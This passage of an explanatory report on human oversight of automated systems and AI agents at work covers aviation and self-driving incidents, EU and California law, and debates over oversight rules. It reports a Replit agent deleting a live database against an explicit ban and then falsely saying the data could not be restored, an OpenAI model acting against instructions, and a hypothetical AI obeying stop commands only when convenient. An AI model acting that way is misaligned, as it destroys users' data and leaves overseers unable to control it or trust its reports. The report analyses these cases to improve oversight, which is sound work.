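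NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew reacted as Boeing and the regulator had assumed. An employer makes a similar assumption if it measures how well people stop an agent when nothing else is wrong. In a real failure, the error that misleads the agent may also trigger several confusing messages to its supervisor.

A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used the cutout switches, saw the problem return when they turned the system back on, switched it off again and flew to their destination by hand. But Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the log did not record the shaking control column or the checklist that the crew had used. The next crew therefore took over without information that would have helped them handle the fault.

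Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and acts only once for each steep-angle event. Few office agents can do comparable damage, but they can undo a person's correction, as Boeing's original software did. If a recruiter cancels an agent's message but the rule that produced it stays in force, the agent may send the message the next day.

### A person who was there to watch

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's 2019 investigation found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the collision.

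The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It could not classify someone away from a crossing as a pedestrian. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, held back any hard braking for one second, then sounded a warning with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had added the braking delay because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason.

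The software and Vasquez both acted too late, the software because it misinterpreted the information it had, and Vasquez because she wasn't looking at the road. In setting the alarm threshold, Uber had accepted slower braking in return for fewer false alarms. It relied on the operator to intervene during the resulting one-second delay without alerting her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode, to keep the two systems from giving conflicting commands.

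The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency. The company had earlier reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. In laboratory experiments, people miss more failures when automation has performed consistently and they have another task to do. Uber's operators worked in similar conditions for whole shifts, although Vasquez's other activity was not part of her job.

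### Agents that acted against instructions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but according to his public posts, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the deletion could not be reversed, but he was able to restore the data.

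The agent should not have deleted the data, and its false report could have led to a second failure if Lemkin had believed it and not attempted the recovery. His information about the damage came from the agent that had caused it. An employer therefore needs a separate record of what an agent has done and a way to restore data that doesn't depend on the agent.

Lemkin also posted the agent's explanations, including that it had panicked. Many news reports repeated the claim about panicking, but it is poor evidence of the cause. A language model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason did not affect what it did, and this agent had already been wrong about the recovery, which was easy to check.

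Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin's ban on changes had existed only as text that the agent was supposed to follow. Both measures replace such instructions with limits that the software enforces, much as the local control system in Google's data centres checks the AI's commands.

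A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a long-running model that had acted against instructions. The pause was a control action, and its value depended on how soon the company noticed the problem and how much the model had done by then. A long-running agent may take many actions between two human checks.

Barrett and colleagues give an example of an AI system that obeys a stop command only when stopping doesn't interfere with its own goals. Disobedience alone doesn't show that an agent behaves this way, since the agent may have lost track of an instruction during a long task or interpreted it too narrowly. Either way, an employer shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation to stop it, and can instead withdraw its access to accounts and data.

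### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs moral and legal responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea through cases such as the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

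The idea resembles the accountability–authority asymmetry that Lee and colleagues found among bank staff, who had to answer for loan decisions they couldn't change. Elish's term describes what can happen to such people after a serious failure.

| Case | Person nearest the failure | Where responsibility fell | Fit with Elish's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alarms | Nurses and other ward staff | The Joint Commission points to settings, staffing, training and equipment | Unclear; its review doesn't cover what happened to individual staff |
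| Milford Haven | Two control-room operators | HSE's findings mostly concern maintenance, design and plant changes | Weak |
| Air Canada | The customer | The airline paid | The airline tried to shift responsibility, but the tribunal refused |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The pilots | Investigators spread it widely, and Boeing paid large penalties | Partial |
| Uber | The safety operator | She was convicted, and prosecutors did not charge Uber | Strong |
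| Replit | The user | The company apologised and changed its product | Weak |
| OpenAI | Staff using the model | The company paused its own model | Unclear |

The Uber case fits Elish's term best. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had more control than the term suggests, because she could have watched the road. But she had no say over the software's delay, the disabled brakes or the decision to have one operator in each car. The criminal case covered only her part in the accident.

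After the 737 MAX crashes, blame shifted from the pilots toward Boeing. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures in some cases. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that in October, Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge, most of it in compensation to airlines and victims' families. A jury later acquitted a former Boeing technical pilot, the only person US prosecutors had charged.

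The nearest person therefore doesn't always take the blame. A thorough investigation can shift it to the designers and managers, and in Moffatt's case a small tribunal did so without such an investigation. Blaming the nearest person may still be more common than these cases suggest. An employer who reprimands a clerk for approving an agent's wrong payment publishes no report, and nobody outside the firm asks whether the clerk had time to read the request.

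An employer can look for a crumple zone before anything goes wrong. For each serious action that an agent can take, the employer can write down who is supposed to stop it, what that person will see and how long they will have to act. A person who gets a warning 0.2 seconds before a collision, or 300 approval prompts in an afternoon, can't provide the oversight that the employer is counting on.

### Why incident reports don't give rates

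Investigations can establish how a failure happened, but the number of known cases says little about how often it happens. That number depends on three things:

known cases = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that become known

Suppose chatbots give a million answers, one in 1,000 is wrong, and one in 1,000 of the wrong answers leads to a published complaint. Suppose also that agents carry out 10,000 database jobs, one in 10,000 destroys live data, and every loss becomes public. Each role then produces one known case, although the chatbots' failure rate is ten times higher. Counting only the published cases would make the two roles look equally reliable.

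Counts of alarm-related deaths in hospitals differ by source. The Joint Commission's database contains 98 alarm-related events over 42 months, including 80 deaths, or about two a month. The Joint Commission also cites a US Food and Drug Administration database with 566 such deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, nearly nine a month. The two databases cover different periods and have different reporting rules. The Joint Commission says that most reports to it are voluntary and represent only a small proportion of actual events, so nobody should use them to judge frequency or trends. The large share of deaths in its database doesn't mean that most alarm failures are fatal, since a hospital is more likely to report a death than a delay that did no lasting harm.

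Near misses are even less likely to enter the record, because nobody has to explain a loss. The previous Lion Air flight was a near miss, and an incomplete log entry hid what its crew had learned. An employer can do better by recording every action its own agents take, every failure, and every error that a person stops in time. It can then calculate the failure rate per action, which no collection of published accidents allows. Few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept such a log.

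## Legal duties of human oversight

An employer's legal duties depend partly on an agent's role and partly on whom it affects. Among monitoring agents, for example, one that reports slow workers triggers many more duties than one that reports late invoices. The main European and American rules on oversight at work concern decisions about people, such as hiring, task assignment and dismissal. As of October 2026, several of these rules have been enacted but don't apply yet.

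### Workplace uses that count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest operating requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists several uses in employment:

- recruiting or selecting people, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates
- making decisions that affect working terms, promotion or dismissal
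- allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour

The list can include one system and exclude another that has the same role in Alter's classification. For example, software that gives the busiest station to the fastest worker is included, while software that gives the next shift to whoever is free probably is not, although both have the role of controlling activities.

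Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance or reliability. At PQR Corp, Alter's invented company, AlgoComm could probably qualify if it only scheduled interviews, but AlgoRank could not because it scores applicants. Borderline cases remain unsettled. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's classification guidelines are still a draft.

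### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. PQR Corp is a deployer, and its vendor is the provider. *Article 14*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

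1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
5. stop the system safely

An approval prompt alone provides only part of the fourth ability listed in Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which is to decide not to use a system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so an agent may act alone if someone can understand, correct and stop it.

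Under Article 26, an employer that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it temporarily if there is reason to think it poses a risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives, and it must tell job applicants if it uses such a system in decisions about them. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

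Under the requirement of authority, the bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed would not qualify as overseers, because they could neither see why software had refused a loan nor change the result. However, Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. An employer could appoint a well-trained recruiter with power to reverse any rejection, then send her 400 rejections a day to review. She might argue that this workload denies her the necessary support, but the Act contains no figure for deciding whether it does.

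The Act lets member states keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers, and it leaves existing duties to consult workers in place (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 92*). In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees, so an employer may need their agreement before using an agent.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment published on EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for employment systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. According to its recitals, the amendment postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

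Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model of the system, so if one customer was lawfully using AlgoRank in November 2027, another could start using the same version in 2028 without taking on the high-risk duties. An agent may well lose this exemption if its vendor regularly replaces the underlying AI model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

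The amendment also weakened a duty that covers AI systems at every risk level. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Other provisions were not postponed. Since August 2026, providers have had to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This would cover AlgoComm's conversations with applicants. The right to an explanation of significant decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86) also kept its August 2026 date, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until then.

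### Reading emotions at work

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants, but limit it to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. An agent that rates a candidate's enthusiasm from her expression in a video interview is therefore illegal, while one that uses her written answers is outside this ban but would still be a high-risk recruitment system. Detecting fatigue doesn't count as inferring an emotion, so a system can warn a driver who is falling asleep.

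California will have a similar rule from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. The law allows surveillance for safety, but the scope of that exception is unclear.

### Decisions without a person

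The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the 2026 amendment leaves it unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Rejecting a job application normally has such an effect.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because an applicant who needs the job can't easily refuse. The contract exception is more promising for very large applicant pools. European data protection authorities give the example of a popular employer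 that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without first using automation to filter out irrelevant applications.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word is difficult to interpret. Data protection authorities' guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so Article 22 still applies if a person merely clicks to approve it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their role was much more than symbolic.

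In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. If the same reasoning applies to hiring, a vendor that ranks applicants could be making decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the employer sends the rejections.

### People who work through platforms

The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) has more specific rules for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account. Platforms must also give written reasons for such decisions and, if the person asks for a review, reply within two weeks.

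The directive covers everyday control as well as dismissal. At least every two years, a platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect people's work. Overseers must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A platform may not use software in a way that puts undue pressure on platform workers or endangers their health. This rule could restrict systems like the one that gave Chinese riders less and less time for deliveries.

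Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a state does so, workers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. The details of the national laws will differ between countries.

### California's limits on firing by software

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on automated discipline and dismissal that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

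National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that analyses timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. The employee's file may show that she was on legally protected leave, but a reviewer who looked only at the timecards would miss this and confirm the absences. The law seems to permit a check of the timecards alone, since it lets the reviewer use the same data as the software.

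An employer that relies primarily on such a system must afterward tell the employee so in a separate written notice, which also confirms that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of her data that the system used. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily". Employers still have reason to be cautious, because once someone shows that software played a part in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

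The law is narrower than its sponsors first wanted. Newsom vetoed a 2025 version that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later removed a worker's right to sue for damages and required a description of the worker's data instead of a copy of 12 months of it. The state can still enforce the law with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. This is a small sum for a large employer, but courts can award further remedies.

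Separate state privacy rules do cover hiring. From January 2027, larger businesses that use software to replace human judgement in employment decisions must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, unless an exception applies, let them opt out. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. California already prohibits employers from disciplining warehouse workers for missing a quota that leaves no time for breaks, which limits what controlling agents can do whether or not a person reviews the discipline.

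Elsewhere, the main rules in force concern notice and discrimination more than oversight. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it in hiring, discipline or dismissal. New York City requires software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion to have had an independent bias audit within the past year, but neither rule requires anyone to review individual decisions.

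### One hiring agent in three versions

Suppose there are three versions of AlgoRank. One ranks all applicants for a hiring manager to choose from, one rejects everyone below a certain score unless a recruiter objects within a day, and one decides whom to hire by itself. The table shows what each version would trigger where the rules apply. In the last row, the agent selects employees for dismissal instead, because SB 947 doesn't cover hiring.

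| Rule | Agent ranks | Agent rejects unless a person objects | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk: Articles 14 and 26 apply | Same | Same |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies if the manager draws strongly on the ranking | Applies to rejections that nobody meaningfully reviews | Applies: the employer needs an exception and must usually offer human review |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Don't apply if the manager's review is genuine | Apply to unreviewed rejections | Apply |
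| Illinois | Notice and a ban on discriminatory effects | Same | Same |
| New York City | Bias audit if the ranking outweighs every other criterion | Bias audit, if the score determines the rejection | Bias audit |
| SB 947, if used for dismissals, from July 2027 | Corroboration and notice if the employer relies primarily on the ranking | Illegal if nobody reviews the case; otherwise probably corroboration and notice | Illegal |

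The AI Act treats all three versions of AlgoRank alike because it classifies the system by its purpose, but the duties become harder to meet as the agent does more. A manager who reads applications can disagree with a ranking in the course of her work. If the agent decides alone, the employer has to arrange for someone to look for its mistakes, for instance by reviewing a sample of rejected applicants.

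Under most of the other rules, the duties depend on what the person does. If the agent in the second version proposes 300 rejections and the recruiter opens 20 of them, the other 280 look like solely automated decisions, even though she could have stopped any of them. The first version can raise the same problem if the manager never reads past the top ten. An employer that wants to rely on human involvement should keep evidence of it, such as which applications the person opened and how often she disagreed with the agent.

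None of these rules lets the employer pass its duties to an employee. An article in the National Law Review on agents with human names advises employers that responsibility for an agent's mistakes falls on the employee who deployed it, but cites no statute. A firm may discipline that employee under its own policies, but it is still responsible to regulators and applicants, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. The article also raises the unsettled question of whether an agent that writes from a company email address could commit the employer to an arrangement such as a period of leave.

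### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight rest on a false assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that people can override the software, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

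Green argues that none of these three approaches works reliably. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a superficial check. The power to override helps only if people use it in the right cases, and the research he reviews suggests they often defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. Requirements for meaningful involvement usually depend on explanations or training, which haven't reliably solved either problem. In Anthropic's later study of approval prompts, testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, which supports his argument.

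His second objection is that ineffective oversight can do more harm than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software too inaccurate to use alone by promising that an official will check its output. When the software fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. SB 947 illustrates this risk because the notice to a dismissed employee must confirm that a human corroborated the output, but need not include how long the review took or how often that reviewer disagrees with the software.

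Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works, for example from experiments with the people who would do it. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This moves the burden of proof from the overseer, who has to catch each error, to the institution that wants the software.

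Green wrote about governments, but a private employer has no electorate to consult. The closest equivalents are works councils, collective agreements and the evaluations that the Platform Work Directive requires every two years. These give workers some influence, but job applicants have no role in any of them.

### Replies to Green

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides improving accuracy, people in automated systems can justify decisions, treat those affected with dignity, or slow a process down. A recruiter who never improves on AlgoRank's choices could still listen to a rejected applicant and explain the result. But Crootof and her colleagues share much of Green's concern. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role, since someone assigned to explain decisions may be badly placed to correct them.

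Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act mainly addresses the first two conditions. It partly addresses the third by naming automation bias, although the 2010 review of complacency and bias suggests that awareness alone won't prevent it. The fourth depends on the employer, since a recruiter whose manager rewards speed has a reason to approve everything.

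Green's evidence is strongest against oversight in which a person watches a stream of mostly correct decisions for the rare mistake. Reviewing a decision at the request of the person affected is easier. An employee dismissed for absence, for example, knows she was on leave and can point the reviewer to the proof. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive both provide for this kind of review. Such review fails when people don't know they have grounds to complain. This is common in hiring, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the employer treated the others.

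These replies do little to weaken Green's demand for evidence. Neither the AI Act nor SB 947 requires an employer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before relying on those reviewers.
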